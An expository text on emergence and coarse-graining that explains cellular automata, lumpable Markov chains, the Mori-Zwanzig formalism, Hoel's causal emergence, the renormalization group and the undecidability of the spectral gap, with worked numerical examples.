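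An irreducible automaton can also be built to have a fully predictable higher level. Suppose each cell carries a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. Ignoring the letters leaves rule 128, which is predictable. Israeli and Goldenfeld use this example to show that nontrivial cases can exist. But its two automata do not affect each other, whereas the higher level of a gas comes from its molecules' own motion.

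Rule 110 can also imitate simple automata if we write each of their cells as a suitable block of cells. *Cross-boundary Behavioural Reprogrammability Reveals Evidence of Pervasive Universality* (2015) treats an automaton imitated this way as a coarse-grained description of the one that imitates it. But the imitation works only for starting rows made of the right blocks, whereas Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition covers every row.

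Others have described the result more strongly than the examples justify. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) reports that rule 110 became "a much simpler predictable system" after coarse-graining, but does not mention that the simpler system is always white. Francois, responding to a *New Scientist* article that presented the method as a way to overcome unpredictability, accepts that it is useful in some cases but notes that we can only learn what larger blocks will give by trying them.

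He also reports that two members of Wolfram's company disagreed about it. Todd Rowland thought the coarse patterns were too simple to help anyone understand complex behaviour. Jason Cawley had coarse-grained rule 54 to 62 colours and got a pattern so complex that he thought it might help prove that a class 3 rule is universal.

Both reactions are reasonable, because the condition does not measure how much we learn from a coarse-graining. Weeks, Polack and Stepney, in *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*, therefore also use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. They found that some valid coarse-grainings score high. A row that is always white would score zero, since we learn nothing about the cells underneath by seeing it.

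### Are almost all automata simple at large scales?

Israeli and Goldenfeld also argue that almost every cellular automaton, with any number of colours, has a coarse-graining at a large enough scale. They start from the table that lists what each combination of three blocks becomes. For an elementary rule and blocks of four cells, the table has 4,096 entries of four binary digits each, or 16,384 digits. The eight digits of the original rule determine all of them, because a short program can run the rule for four steps on every combination. For blocks of seven cells, the same eight digits determine a table of about 14.7 million digits.

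The table's algorithmic complexity relative to its length therefore shrinks towards zero as the blocks grow. Israeli and Goldenfeld reason that a table with so little information must have many regularities, which make it more likely that some projection works. They found some support for this with blocks of two, where about a third of the elementary rules have a projection onto black and white, compared with about one in 16 million four-colour rules chosen at random.

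They also generated random rules of limited complexity by filling most of each table with digits that a random function computed from the few digits before them. Simpler tables had a projection more often, and the share approached 100% for the simplest. This held even when they allowed only projections that make exactly half of the states black, which excludes marking a single impossible state. Many of the rules with a projection still behaved in complex ways.

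Israeli and Goldenfeld say they could not prove the step from a short description to a working projection, so it remains a conjecture. Their large-scale test on the block tables of actual automata looked only for impossible blocks. They sampled 10,000 rules for each combination of block length and number of colours, and the share with an impossible block approached 100% as the blocks grew. From this they conclude that almost all automata coarse-grain to rule 0 at some scale, which is the coarse-graining they called trivial for rule 110.

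A short description also doesn't guarantee quick prediction, as we saw with the rows of rule 30. Eight digits determine rule 30's block tables at every block length, as they do for rule 146, but no search has found a projection for rule 30's tables.

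## When higher-level variables are enough

Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition for coarse-graining an automaton requires the projected row to follow a rule of its own from every starting row. Many scientific models include chance, so their higher-level variables can't have a single fixed future. Those variables are still closed if also knowing the microscopic detail wouldn't improve forecasts of them. Fluid dynamics comes close to this. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, point out that a simulation of molecules has to track each particle's position and momentum, whereas fluid dynamics predicts a flow from a few bulk properties such as mass and pressure.

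### Merging two states

A Markov chain is a system that jumps at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. Suppose one has three states and these probabilities at each step:

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Suppose our instrument cannot tell A from B, so we merge them into one state, M. The system moves to C with probability 0.1 from either A or B, so it also moves from M to C with probability 0.1. From C it moves to M with probability 0.5. M and C therefore form a Markov chain of their own, and knowing whether the system is in A or B would not improve a forecast of M and C. Mathematicians call the original chain lumpable.

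Change the row for B to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the merged chain is no longer closed. The probability of moving from M to C is now 0.1 if the system is in A and 0.3 if it is in B. Someone who sees only M and C can still learn something from the past. The system always enters M through A, so on arrival the forecast for C is 0.1. If it is still in M one step later, it is in A with probability 0.6/0.9 and in B with probability 0.3/0.9, and the forecast rises to 2/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 0.3, or about 0.17. Repeating the calculation gives:

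| Steps since entering M | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being in B | 0 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Forecast for C at the next step | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Merging states gives the originally memoryless chain a memory. Even an observer who remembers every past observation ends up forecasting 0.2, when the correct forecast is 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the hidden state.

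### Where the discarded detail goes

In the 1960s the physicists Robert Zwanzig and Hazime Mori worked out in general what happens to the detail that a higher-level description leaves out. A hot drink in a mug shows the idea with only two variables. Let x be the drink's temperature above that of the room, and y the mug's. The drink loses heat to the air and exchanges heat with the mug, whose temperature moves towards the drink's at a rate k:

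dx/dt = -x - (x - y)

dy/dt = k(x - y)

Time is in hours. To get a law for the drink alone, we solve the second equation for y and substitute the result into the first:

dx/dt = -2x(t) + k ∫ e^(-k(t - s)) x(s) ds + e^(-kt) y(0)

The integral runs over every earlier time s, from 0 to t. The equation is exact. Its first term depends on the drink's present temperature. The second is a memory term that adds up the drink's past temperatures, giving older ones less weight. The third depends on the mug's starting temperature, which someone who measures only the drink does not know, so for them this term is noise.

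If the mug is thin and k is 100, it catches up with the drink in about 36 seconds. The drink cools by only about 1% in that time, so the memory term is almost equal to x(t). The noise term halves every 25 seconds. After a few minutes the law is very nearly dx/dt = -x, so the drink's current temperature is enough to predict its later temperature. If k is 1, the mug takes about an hour to respond, and two drinks at the same temperature can cool at different rates because one mug started out warmer.

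The Mori-Zwanzig formalism applies to any chosen variables of a system with exact laws, including a gas. It writes their rate of change as the sum of three terms: one that depends on their current values, a memory term that depends on their past values, and a noise term that depends on the starting microstate. Because of the noise, a deterministic system can have a higher-level law that looks random. Computing the memory and noise exactly is usually as hard as solving the original equations, so the formalism saves work only when we can neglect or approximate them.

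When the discarded variables change much faster than the ones we keep, we can often forecast without separate terms for memory and noise. The memory then becomes a correction to the term that depends on the present values of the variables we keep, and rapid noise tends to average out. Strong noise may not. For example, the tiny particles that pollen grains release in water are so light that the impacts of molecules visibly jostle them, so a forecast of their paths has to include the noise even if it ignores the memory.

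Separated timescales can also make the merged state nearly sufficient for prediction when a chain is not lumpable. Suppose that A and B switch with the same probabilities as before, 0.3 and 0.2, but move to C a thousand times more rarely, with probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.0003. The effect of having entered through A halves at each step, while the system typically stays in M for about 4,500 steps. For nearly all of that time, the forecast probability of moving to C at the next step is 0.00022. The merged chain is not exactly closed, but an observer who ignores the past predicts almost as well as one who uses it.

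### Three kinds of closure

In *Software in the natural world*, Fernando Rosas and colleagues distinguish three ways a higher level can be self-contained, and compare such a level to software. When a computer runs c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, whatever the electrons in the transistors are doing.

A higher level is informationally closed if its own past gives as much information about its future as the entire microscopic past does. Because this condition uses the level's whole past, not just its current state, a level can meet it without being lumpable. Suppose a system cycles through four states, a, b, c and d, in that order, and we record the first two as A and the last two as B. The record is AABBAABB and so on. The latest letter does not determine the next one, but the latest two do, so the record is informationally closed.

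Causal closure compares two models. One is the higher level's ε-machine, the smallest model that predicts the higher level as well as its own past allows. To build it, we group all the pasts that give the same probabilities for every possible future, and each group becomes one state. The merged chain with probabilities 0.1 and 0.1 needs two states, M and C. With 0.1 and 0.3 it needs infinitely many, because the forecast differs for each number of steps since the system entered M. The original chain needs only three, so a coarser description can require a larger model.

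The other model, which Rosas and colleagues call the υ-machine, groups microscopic pasts by what they imply for the higher level's future. For the merged chain with 0.1 and 0.3, it has three states, A, B and C. The higher level is causally closed if the two machines have equivalent states, as they do for the chain with 0.1 and 0.1. Rosas and colleagues prove that a level is causally closed exactly when it is informationally closed. They add that causal closure has implications for interventions only if the microscopic description leaves nothing out. Otherwise the machines identify variables that are useful for prediction but may not be causes.

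A level is computationally closed if we can get its ε-machine by merging states of the microscopic ε-machine. When the higher-level variable depends only on the present microstate, informational closure implies computational closure, but the reverse does not hold. A counterexample is a four-state chain that works like a device that displays coin tosses and already stores the next one. Past tosses don't help predict the next toss, so the display's ε-machine has a single state, which we can get by merging all the microscopic ones. The display is therefore computationally closed. It is not informationally closed, because anyone who could look inside the device would know the next toss.

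Informational closure also has a weakness, because it holds for a variable that has the same value whatever the starting state, and for noise that nothing can predict. In both cases the ε-machine has only one state, and Rosas and colleagues call these levels trivial. By the same test, the always-white rows that Israeli and Goldenfeld obtained from rule 110 are trivial too.

### Gases, magnets and memories

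One example is the Ehrenfest model of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step we pick one of n molecules at random and move it to the other chamber with probability q. If z molecules are in the left chamber, the number there falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n - z)/n. With 40 molecules, 30 of them on the left, and q = 0.8, these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, whichever 30 molecules are on the left. A chain with 41 states therefore predicts the count as well as the full description, which has about a trillion states.

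The same reasoning can reduce the computation needed to simulate people. If refugees' decisions to move depend only on where they are, a model can track the number of people in each place without tracking individuals. The amount of computation then depends mainly on the number of places.

A variable can also be closed while carrying very little information about the system. In a ring of cells running rule 150, each cell contributes to three cells in the next row, so the number of black cells stays odd or stays even. Whether it is odd or even is therefore a closed variable, and it stores one bit of information about the starting row. Under rule 60, each cell contributes to two cells, so the number is even after the first step whatever the starting row was, and the variable stores no information about that row.

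Rosas and colleagues also report that the energy of an Ising magnet is closed. Their proof assumes that swapping the states of any two atoms leaves the energy unchanged, which requires every atom to affect every other equally. In a ring of atoms that affect only their neighbours, the energy depends on the number of boundaries between stretches pointing up and stretches pointing down. A single reversed atom and a reversed block of ten each have two boundaries, so their energies are equal. But one flip can remove both boundaries only when a single atom is reversed, so the present energy does not determine the probability that the energy will fall.

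Their last example is the Hopfield network, a simple model of associative memory whose neurons are either on or off. The strength of the connection between two neurons depends on how often they agree in the patterns the network stores, so the input to each neuron depends only on how closely the whole network currently resembles each pattern. In a network of 1,000 neurons that stores five patterns, the five measures of resemblance are therefore enough to make the best possible forecast of their own values at the next step.

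These are all models with known rules. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that the framework is difficult to apply to measurements of large systems, mainly because the ε-machines of such systems can be very large.

### Hoel's causal emergence

In 2013 Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed a theory of causal emergence, in which a higher level can have stronger causal relationships than the microscopic level beneath it. They measured this with effective information, which is how much a system's current state tells us about its next one when we set the current state at random, with every state equally likely. It equals the uncertainty about the next state when we don't know which state we set, minus the average uncertainty when we do.

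Suppose a system has four states. From 1, 2 or 3 it jumps to 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and from 4 it stays in 4. We set the starting state at random, with all four equally likely. If we don't know which state we set, all four next states are equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. If we know that we set 1, 2 or 3, three next states are equally likely, which is log₂ 3 or 1.585 bits. If we know that we set 4, the uncertainty is zero. The average over the four starting states is 1.189 bits, so the effective information is 2 - 1.189 = 0.811 bits.

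If we merge states 1, 2 and 3 into a state M, the system stays in M when set to M and in 4 when set to 4. The uncertainty about its next state is 1 bit if we don't know which we set and zero if we do, so the effective information is 1 bit, higher than for the microscopic description. Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017) reports Hoel's comparison with error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits 111 in place of 1, a receiver who gets 101 can still read it correctly. Similarly, jumps among 1, 2 and 3 are noise in the microscopic description but make no difference to M.

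### The choice of interventions

Critics object that the gain comes from the chosen distribution of interventions. In the microscopic test we set the system to 1, 2 or 3 with probability 3/4, but in the higher-level test we set it to M with probability only 1/2. If we give M a probability of 3/4 in both tests, both descriptions give 0.811 bits. If we give it 1/2 in both, they both give 1 bit. When the distributions match, coarse-graining cannot increase this kind of information, because the merged states are a function of the original ones.

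Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, replies that each scale needs its own interventions. To test whether a light switch controls a bulb, we compare up with down and do not weight the two positions by how many atoms each involves. But he agrees that a theory of emergence should not depend on this choice, and he replaces effective information. He writes in *Now published*, on his blog The Intrinsic Perspective, that the original theory had "holes and flaws".

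The new score is the sum of determinism and specificity minus 1, where both quantities lie between 0 and 1. Determinism is high when each state leads to a predictable next state, and specificity is high when different states lead to different next states. The score equals the effective information divided by log₂ of the number of states. In our example it rises from 0.811/2, or about 0.41, to 1. The new score also detects cases that the old measure missed. For example, if a system has eight states in two groups of four and jumps at random within its group, merging each group into one state leaves the effective information at 1 bit but raises the new score from 1/3 to 1.

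Hoel shows that the new score can rise even when the higher-level distribution is a direct coarse-graining of the microscopic one. In the four-state example, giving M a weight of three quarters raises the score from 0.41 to 0.81. But the information is 0.811 bits at both levels. The score doubles because it is the information divided by the base-2 logarithm of the number of states, which is 2 for four states and 1 for two. So the reply succeeds only if a cause is stronger when it settles a larger share of fewer possibilities.

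A high score also does not guarantee closure. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* notes that the original theory picks the level with the most effective information without counting errors in closure, and that later versions by others also require macrostates to predict microstates to a set accuracy. Hoel (2025) discarded levels that did not preserve the microscopic dynamics. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, dropped this check because, they say, it did not change their results significantly. Suppose that state 1 leads to 1 or 2 with equal probability, state 2 leads to 1 or 2 with probability 0.49 each and to 3 with probability 0.02, and state 3 always stays in 3. Merging 1 and 2 raises the score from 0.55 to 0.96, although the probability of moving to 3 still depends on whether the system is in state 1, where it is 0, or state 2, where it is 0.02.

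Jansma and Hoel also extended the theory from a single sequence of ever-coarser descriptions to every possible grouping of the states. They define a grouping's contribution as how much its score exceeds the best score of any finer grouping beneath it. Of the 52 possible groupings in their five-state example, only four besides the microscopic one contribute anything. Hoel (2026), in *Quantifying emergent complexity*, defines a system's emergent complexity as how widely such contributions spread across its scales.

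*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that Hoel's 2013 theory and similar accounts never define an intervention on a higher-level variable that leaves the lower level alone. Setting the system to the higher-level state M means setting it to one of M's microstates, 1, 2 or 3. If the higher level is closed, the choice of microstate doesn't affect later higher-level states. The intervention then has a well-defined higher-level effect, but it is still an intervention on the microstate.

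Hoel accepts that there is no causal emergence when every microstate has exactly one successor and no two microstates share a successor, because the microscopic score is then already 1. Isolated systems in classical mechanics behave this way. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* presents a gas as a typical case of causal emergence, arguing that its molecules behave randomly. But if the molecules follow Newton's laws exactly in a sealed box, the full microscopic description contains no such randomness, and there is no causal emergence under the theory. Hoel answers that scientific models almost never describe a system this completely, and that a model of the whole universe would leave nobody outside it to intervene.

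### Closure, determination and cost

These tests are all consistent with the lower level determining the higher one. We showed that the chain of M and C is closed by adding up microscopic probabilities, so its law follows from the microscopic law. Hoel takes the same view of his own theory in The Intrinsic Perspective's *I figured out how to engineer emergence*, where he describes higher levels as "firmly reducible" to the microscopic level, even when their causal relationships are stronger.

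Closure also doesn't show that the microscopic system takes a lot of computation to simulate. Simulating every molecule in the Ehrenfest model takes one random choice of molecule and at most one move per step, which is hardly more work than simulating the count. And a closed higher level can be hard to predict. Both layers of Israeli and Goldenfeld's automaton are closed, but the rule 128 layer is easy to predict, while the rule 110 layer is exactly as hard to predict as rule 110 itself.

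## Electrons, magnets and phase transitions

Physicists who study solids and liquids rely heavily on higher-level variables such as density and magnetisation, although they already know the law that governs the parts. Laughlin and Pines (2000), in *The Theory of Everything*, point out that one equation of quantum mechanics covers air, water, rocks and people. Apart from Planck's constant, its only inputs are the masses and charges of the electrons and nuclei. Physicists have solved it accurately for single atoms and small molecules, and the answers agree with experiments in minute detail. But Laughlin and Pines say that nobody can solve it accurately for more than about ten particles, and that no computer ever will.

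### The size of a quantum state

The microstate of a classical gas takes six numbers per molecule, so doubling the number of molecules doubles the amount of numbers needed. The amount needed to describe a quantum state grows much faster. A spin, for example, is a tiny magnet that points either up or down when we measure it. Two spins have four possible results (up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down), and their quantum state assigns each result a number called an amplitude, whose squared size is the probability of that result. Each extra spin doubles the number of results, so N spins need 2^N amplitudes.

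| Spins | Amplitudes | Memory at 16 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 kilobytes |
| 30 | about 10^9 | 17 gigabytes |
| 50 | about 10^15 | 18 petabytes |
| 300 | about 2 × 10^90 | more bytes than there are atoms in the observable universe |

This is what it takes to write out an arbitrary state in full, but many states have shorter descriptions. If the spins are independent, two amplitudes per spin are enough. In many chains of spins, the lowest-energy state is fairly close to this simple case, and *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) notes that efficient methods can approximate it. A quantum computer could also store the state of 300 spins in 300 two-state components. The table therefore rules out one way of solving the equation, and the limit of ten particles is too pessimistic for many systems.

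### Reduction without reconstruction

Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same simple laws but rejected the "constructionist" idea that someone could start from those laws and reconstruct the world.

One of his examples is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen end is negative and the hydrogen end positive. Quantum mechanics lets the nitrogen pass through the base, turning the pyramid inside out about 3 × 10^10 times a second. A state that does not change with time must be an equal mixture of the two orientations, so it has no negative or positive end. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of the rate. Nobody has observed the still heavier phosphorus trifluoride inverting at a measurable rate, and sugar molecules of about 40 atoms keep their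 left- or right-handed form. In some crystals, so many atoms would have to change together that a reversal would take longer than the age of the universe.

The laws treat both orientations alike, but a large object shows only one of them. Physicists call this broken symmetry, and it is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system. Anderson thought people would hardly ever find such behaviour by working up from the equation. Physicists took 30 years to explain superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some cold metals, after they had every law they needed. They lacked the right idea about how electrons act together, which a faster computer would not necessarily have given them.

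Laughlin and Pines go further than Anderson. In a strong magnetic field, the electrical conductance of a thin semiconductor layer settles at values that give e²/h very accurately, where e is the electron's charge and h is Planck's constant. They argue that this effect cannot be deduced from the equation, because approximate calculations cannot predict an exact result.

However, a proof can establish an exact value without following every electron. In 2015 Matthew Hastings and Spyridon Michalakis proved, for a broad class of models of interacting electrons, that this conductance is a whole-number multiple of e²/h, apart from an error that shrinks very quickly as the system grows. Their proof assumes that the system has a spectral gap, meaning a minimum energy needed to disturb its lowest-energy state. Deriving the gap from the interactions can be far harder.

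### Hard problems and useful approximations

Quantum Monte Carlo methods avoid writing out the whole state. They express a property of the system as a weighted sum over classical arrangements and pick arrangements at random in proportion to their weights. Sampling works well if all the weights are positive. But swapping two electrons reverses the sign of their amplitude, so some weights are negative and the answer is a small difference between two large sums.

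Suppose the positive weights make up 50.5% of the total size and the negative ones 49.5%, so 1% remains after they cancel. The random error after M samples is about 1/√M, so we need 10,000 samples to make the error as small as the remainder. The remainder shrinks exponentially with the size of the system, so doubling the system would typically turn 1% into 0.01%, and we would then need 100 million samples.

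In 2005 Matthias Troyer and Uwe-Jens Wiese proved that a general cure for this sign problem would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Their proof uses magnets with irregular couplings, whose lowest energy is hard to find. Physicists have found cures for several particular models, which the proof does not rule out.

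Density functional theory replaces the full quantum state with the density of electrons at each point in space. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that this density, a function of three coordinates, determines the lowest energy of any number of electrons through one universal formula. Nobody knows the exact formula, and Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved in 2009 that an efficient method for evaluating it would solve every problem whose answers a quantum computer can check efficiently. The density is a sufficient higher-level variable, but using it exactly can be as hard as solving the original problem.

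These results concern the hardest cases, and ordinary materials are often much easier. In many metals and semiconductors, we can treat each electron as moving through the average effect of the others. Some hard cases also matter less in practice, because a laboratory sample will not be in its lowest-energy arrangement if its atoms would take astronomically long to reach it. Window glass, for example, has a lower-energy crystalline form that it does not reach.

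Laughlin and Pines write that approximate calculations explain the sizes of atoms, the strength of chemical bonds and the transparency of some materials. But they call these approximations "art keyed to experiment" and say such methods tend to fail where experiments offer little guidance. They give liquid helium-3 and superconductors that work at unusually high temperatures as examples.

Machine learning has since improved the approximations. In 2025 Microsoft researchers trained a neural network called Skala to approximate the unknown part of the density formula. It predicts the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms to within about one kilocalorie per mole, the usual standard for chemical accuracy. Meta and its partners released OMol25, a collection of more than 100 million density functional calculations, the same year. Programs trained on it predict the forces between atoms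 without calculating the electrons' behaviour, but they reproduce the errors in their training data.

The best methods still fail on some simple-looking models. In the kagome magnet, spins sit on a lattice of triangles that share corners. Neighbouring spins have lower energy when they point in opposite directions, but the three spins on a triangle cannot all do so. In *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026) recount that large simulations in 2011 gave strong evidence for a spectral gap, while simulations in 2017 found signs that there is none. They proved that the gap is at most 0.94 times the strength of the interaction between neighbours, which is the first nontrivial guaranteed limit for this magnet but is too high to settle the dispute.

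### The renormalization group

Near some phase transitions, physicists can make accurate predictions without knowing most of the microscopic detail. If we heat a magnet, its magnetisation falls to zero at a critical temperature Tc. Just below Tc, it is proportional to (Tc - T)^β, where T is the temperature and β is a critical exponent. If we heat a liquid and its vapour in a sealed container of the right size, their densities converge and become equal at the critical point. The difference between the densities follows the same kind of law.

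The renormalization group, which Kenneth Wilson developed in the early 1970s from an idea of Leo Kadanoff's, is a method for calculating such exponents. For the Ising model, the simplified magnet whose atoms point up or down, it repeats three steps:

1. Divide the spins into blocks and represent each block by one spin.
2. Add up the probabilities of all the arrangements that give the same block spins, and find the coupling between block spins that would produce these totals.
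3. Shrink the picture until the block spins are as close together as the original spins were.

Let K be the strength of the coupling between neighbours divided by the temperature, in suitable units. A pair of neighbours contributes a factor e^K to an arrangement's probability if they agree and e^-K if they disagree. In a single chain, we can group the spins into blocks of two and let the first spin represent each block. We then remove every second spin by summing the probability factors over its two possible states.

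If the spins on either side of a removed spin agree, its two states contribute e^(2K) + e^(-2K). If they disagree, its two states contribute 1 + 1 = 2. A direct coupling K' between the two remaining spins would make agreement e^(2K') times as likely as disagreement, so

e^(2K') = (e^(2K) + e^(-2K))/2 = cosh 2K

Starting from K = 1, this gives successive couplings of 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. The calculation is exact, and the coupling shrinks towards zero from any finite starting value. At a large enough scale the spins are independent, so the chain has no lasting magnetisation at any temperature above absolute zero.

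On a square grid, removing spins also creates couplings between more distant spins and among groups of four, so we need an approximation. Alexander Migdal and Kadanoff proposed moving half of the couplings onto the other half before removing any spins. The couplings that remain are then twice as strong, and the formula becomes e^(2K') = cosh 4K. Two magnets that start close together end up far apart:

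| Times blocked | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotter magnet, K | 0.290 | 0.280 | 0.264 | 0.239 | 0.201 | 0.146 | 0.081 | 0.026 |
| Colder magnet, K | 0.320 | 0.331 | 0.349 | 0.381 | 0.439 | 0.546 | 0.752 | 1.159 |

The hotter magnet becomes a set of nearly independent spins, and the colder one becomes strongly ordered. A fixed point lies between them at about K = 0.305, where blocking leaves the coupling unchanged. This is the critical point, where the magnet looks the same at every scale, with patches of up and down spins of all sizes. The approximation is crude, since Lars Onsager's exact solution of the two-dimensional model gives a critical point of K = 0.441.

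Close to the fixed point, each blocking multiplies the coupling's distance from it by about 1.68. It also halves the correlation length, the distance over which spins tend to agree, measured in spacings between spins. If one magnet starts 1.68 times closer to the fixed point than another, it takes one more blocking to reach the same coupling, so its correlation length is twice as long. The correlation length therefore grows as the distance from the critical point raised to the power -ν, where 1.68^ν = 2. This gives ν = 1.34, compared with the exact value of 1. The exponent β depends in a similar way on how much each blocking strengthens the effect of a weak magnetic field.

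### Why fluids and magnets share exponents

A real magnet also has couplings between distant atoms, a particular crystal structure and many other details. Near the fixed point, most of these effects shrink by a constant factor with each blocking. In the Ising model, only the distance from the critical temperature and the outside magnetic field grow. After many blockings, magnets that differ in these details have nearly the same couplings, so they have the same exponents. Physicists call the quantities that shrink "irrelevant". They still change the system, but their effect on its large-scale behaviour near the critical point fades.

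A fluid can reach the same fixed point. If we divide it into small cells, a full cell plays the part of an up spin and an empty cell that of a down spin. The attraction between molecules replaces the coupling. Real fluids are not exactly symmetric between full and empty cells, but the difference does not change the exponents. Experiments agree with the prediction:

| System | β |
|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide, xenon and sulphur hexafluoride, liquid and vapour | 0.32 to 0.33 |
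| Iron difluoride, whose atoms point either way along one axis | about 0.325 |
| Three-dimensional Ising model, calculated | 0.3264 |
| Nickel and europium oxide, whose atoms can point in any direction | 0.37 to 0.38 |
| Model of magnets that can point in any direction, calculated | 0.369 |
| Layered cobalt fluorides, whose layers barely affect one another | about 0.12 |
| Two-dimensional Ising model, exact | 0.125 |
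| Older theories that average over all neighbours | 0.5 |

In iron difluoride and the cobalt fluorides, neighbouring atoms point in opposite directions, so the exponent describes the magnetisation of every second atom. In the table, β changes with the number of dimensions and the directions in which an atom can point, but not when a magnet is replaced with a fluid.

The method predicts exponents much better than it predicts critical temperatures. The critical temperature is 31 °C for carbon dioxide and 374 °C for water. These temperatures depend on the forces between the molecules, so predicting them still requires information about those forces.

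Mathematicians have proved only parts of this picture. In 2012 Alessandro Giuliani, Rafael Greenblatt and Vieri Mastropietro proved that adding weak short-range interactions to the two-dimensional Ising model leaves some of its exponents unchanged. For three-dimensional fluids, the evidence comes from calculations and experiments.

Laughlin and Pines emphasise that this insensitivity also limits what we can learn about the parts. Sound waves in a crystal depend on its stiffness and density, so measuring them reveals little about its atoms. They conclude that we generally cannot deduce such higher-level rules from the microscopic equations. But physicists can use the renormalization group to show, starting from a microscopic model, why most of its details don't affect the large-scale behaviour. They rarely derive the model itself, such as Ising's, from the full equation for electrons and nuclei.

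### Writing a computation into a magnet

Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008), in *More Really is Different*, tried to prove Anderson's claim for infinite Ising magnets at their lowest energy. They designed magnets whose lowest-energy arrangement records the history of a computation.

To see how energy can perform logic, take three spins, a, b and c, each with the value 0 or 1, and give them the energy

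E = ab - 2ac - 2bc + 3c

| a and b | Energy if c = 0 | Energy if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 0 | 3 |
| one 0, one 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both 1 | 1 | 0 |

The lowest-energy value of c is 1 if a and b are both 1, and 0 otherwise, so the spins form an AND gate. Gu and colleagues use blocks of spins as wires, copiers and gates, and arrange them so that only neighbouring spins interact.

Each row of blocks then represents one step of a cellular automaton. A magnetic field along one edge sets the starting row, and the rest of the lattice has its lowest energy only if each row follows from the one before. The lowest-energy arrangement is like the stacked rows of rule 30 that we drew earlier, with time running down the page. If the automaton is universal, as rule 110 is, the arrangement can contain any computation.

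The last step of the construction is to insert large blocks whose spins are all 0 or all 1, depending on the colour of a particular cell. The magnetisation of the whole lattice then depends mainly on the share of black cells over the automaton's entire future. No algorithm can work out this share for every automaton and starting row, so the magnetisation is undecidable.

Gu and colleagues conclude that macroscopic laws about such properties cannot follow from the microscopic interactions, and that a theory of everything might not explain all natural phenomena. The theorem does not support this conclusion, because the interactions and the field at the edge still fix the magnetisation. The theorem also rules out a higher-level law that would let us calculate the magnetisation of every such lattice, since that law would solve the halting problem too. Gu and colleagues suggest that scientists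 could accept some values as axioms, based on experiments or finite simulations, but neither can establish an average over an infinite lattice.

### The spectral gap

A material with a spectral gap usually has only short-range correlations between its parts, and the gap closes at phase transitions driven by something other than heat, such as pressure. In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) proved that no algorithm can decide, for every two-dimensional grid of quantum particles with identical interactions between neighbours, whether the grid has a gap in the limit of infinite size.

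Their construction also stores the history of a computation in a lowest-energy state, but as a quantum superposition. If a Turing machine runs for T steps, the state contains all T steps with equal amplitudes, each labelled with a clock reading. The interactions raise the energy of any state in which one step does not lead to the next.

Cubitt and colleagues encode the input as the binary digits of an angle that appears in the interaction, because the interactions are the same everywhere and there is no special edge on which to write it. A quantum procedure reads those digits and writes them on the tape before the main computation starts.

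They then add an energy penalty for the state in which the machine has halted. For a single machine, the penalty shrinks towards zero as the grid grows, so it would make no difference in an infinite material. They therefore use Raphael Robinson's set of tiles, which can cover the plane only in a pattern that never repeats as a whole. The pattern contains squares with sizes given by powers of 4, and each square has a copy of the machine along one edge. If the machine halts, every square large enough for it to finish contributes a small penalty. The number of these squares grows with the area, so the total energy grows without limit.

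The last step turns this difference in energy into a gap. Each particle gets an extra state, and the total energy is zero when all the particles are in it. In their other states, the particles encode the machines together with a second system that is known to have no gap. If the machine halts, the machines' energy is so high that the zero-energy state is the lowest, and every other state is at least one unit above it. If it never halts, the machines' energy does not rise above zero, and the second system adds a continuous range of energies just above the lowest. The material therefore has a gap exactly when the machine halts.

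Such a material can appear gapless at every size we simulate and then suddenly develop a gap at a larger size. No algorithm can calculate that size in general, so extrapolating from small systems cannot work for every material. Cubitt and colleagues acknowledge that their models are highly artificial, with an enormous number of possible states per particle.

*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) extends the undecidability result to chains, which are usually much easier to analyse. *Uncomputability of Phase Diagrams* (2019) constructs a material with one adjustable parameter and shows that no algorithm can determine, in general, which values of the parameter give a gap. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) describes a family with a single phase transition, whose position depends on Chaitin's constant, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts.

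Using the renormalization group does not avoid the problem. *Uncomputably Complex Renormalisation Group Flows* (2021) gives a blocking procedure for Cubitt and colleagues' material, and a computer can calculate every step of it. But no algorithm can determine where the steps eventually lead, because that depends on whether the encoded machine halts.

Earlier proofs concerned finite systems with chosen edges, which can affect the gap. Xu and colleagues define the gap for an infinite system without edges. To test whether a gap of a given size is possible, their algorithm looks for a consistent set of measurement averages in a finite region that is compatible with it. If there is none, the gap must be smaller. Checking larger regions eventually rules out every value above the true gap, but no general algorithm can produce lower limits that converge to it. This is why Xu and colleagues could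 prove an upper limit on the kagome magnet's gap without showing whether it has a gap at all.

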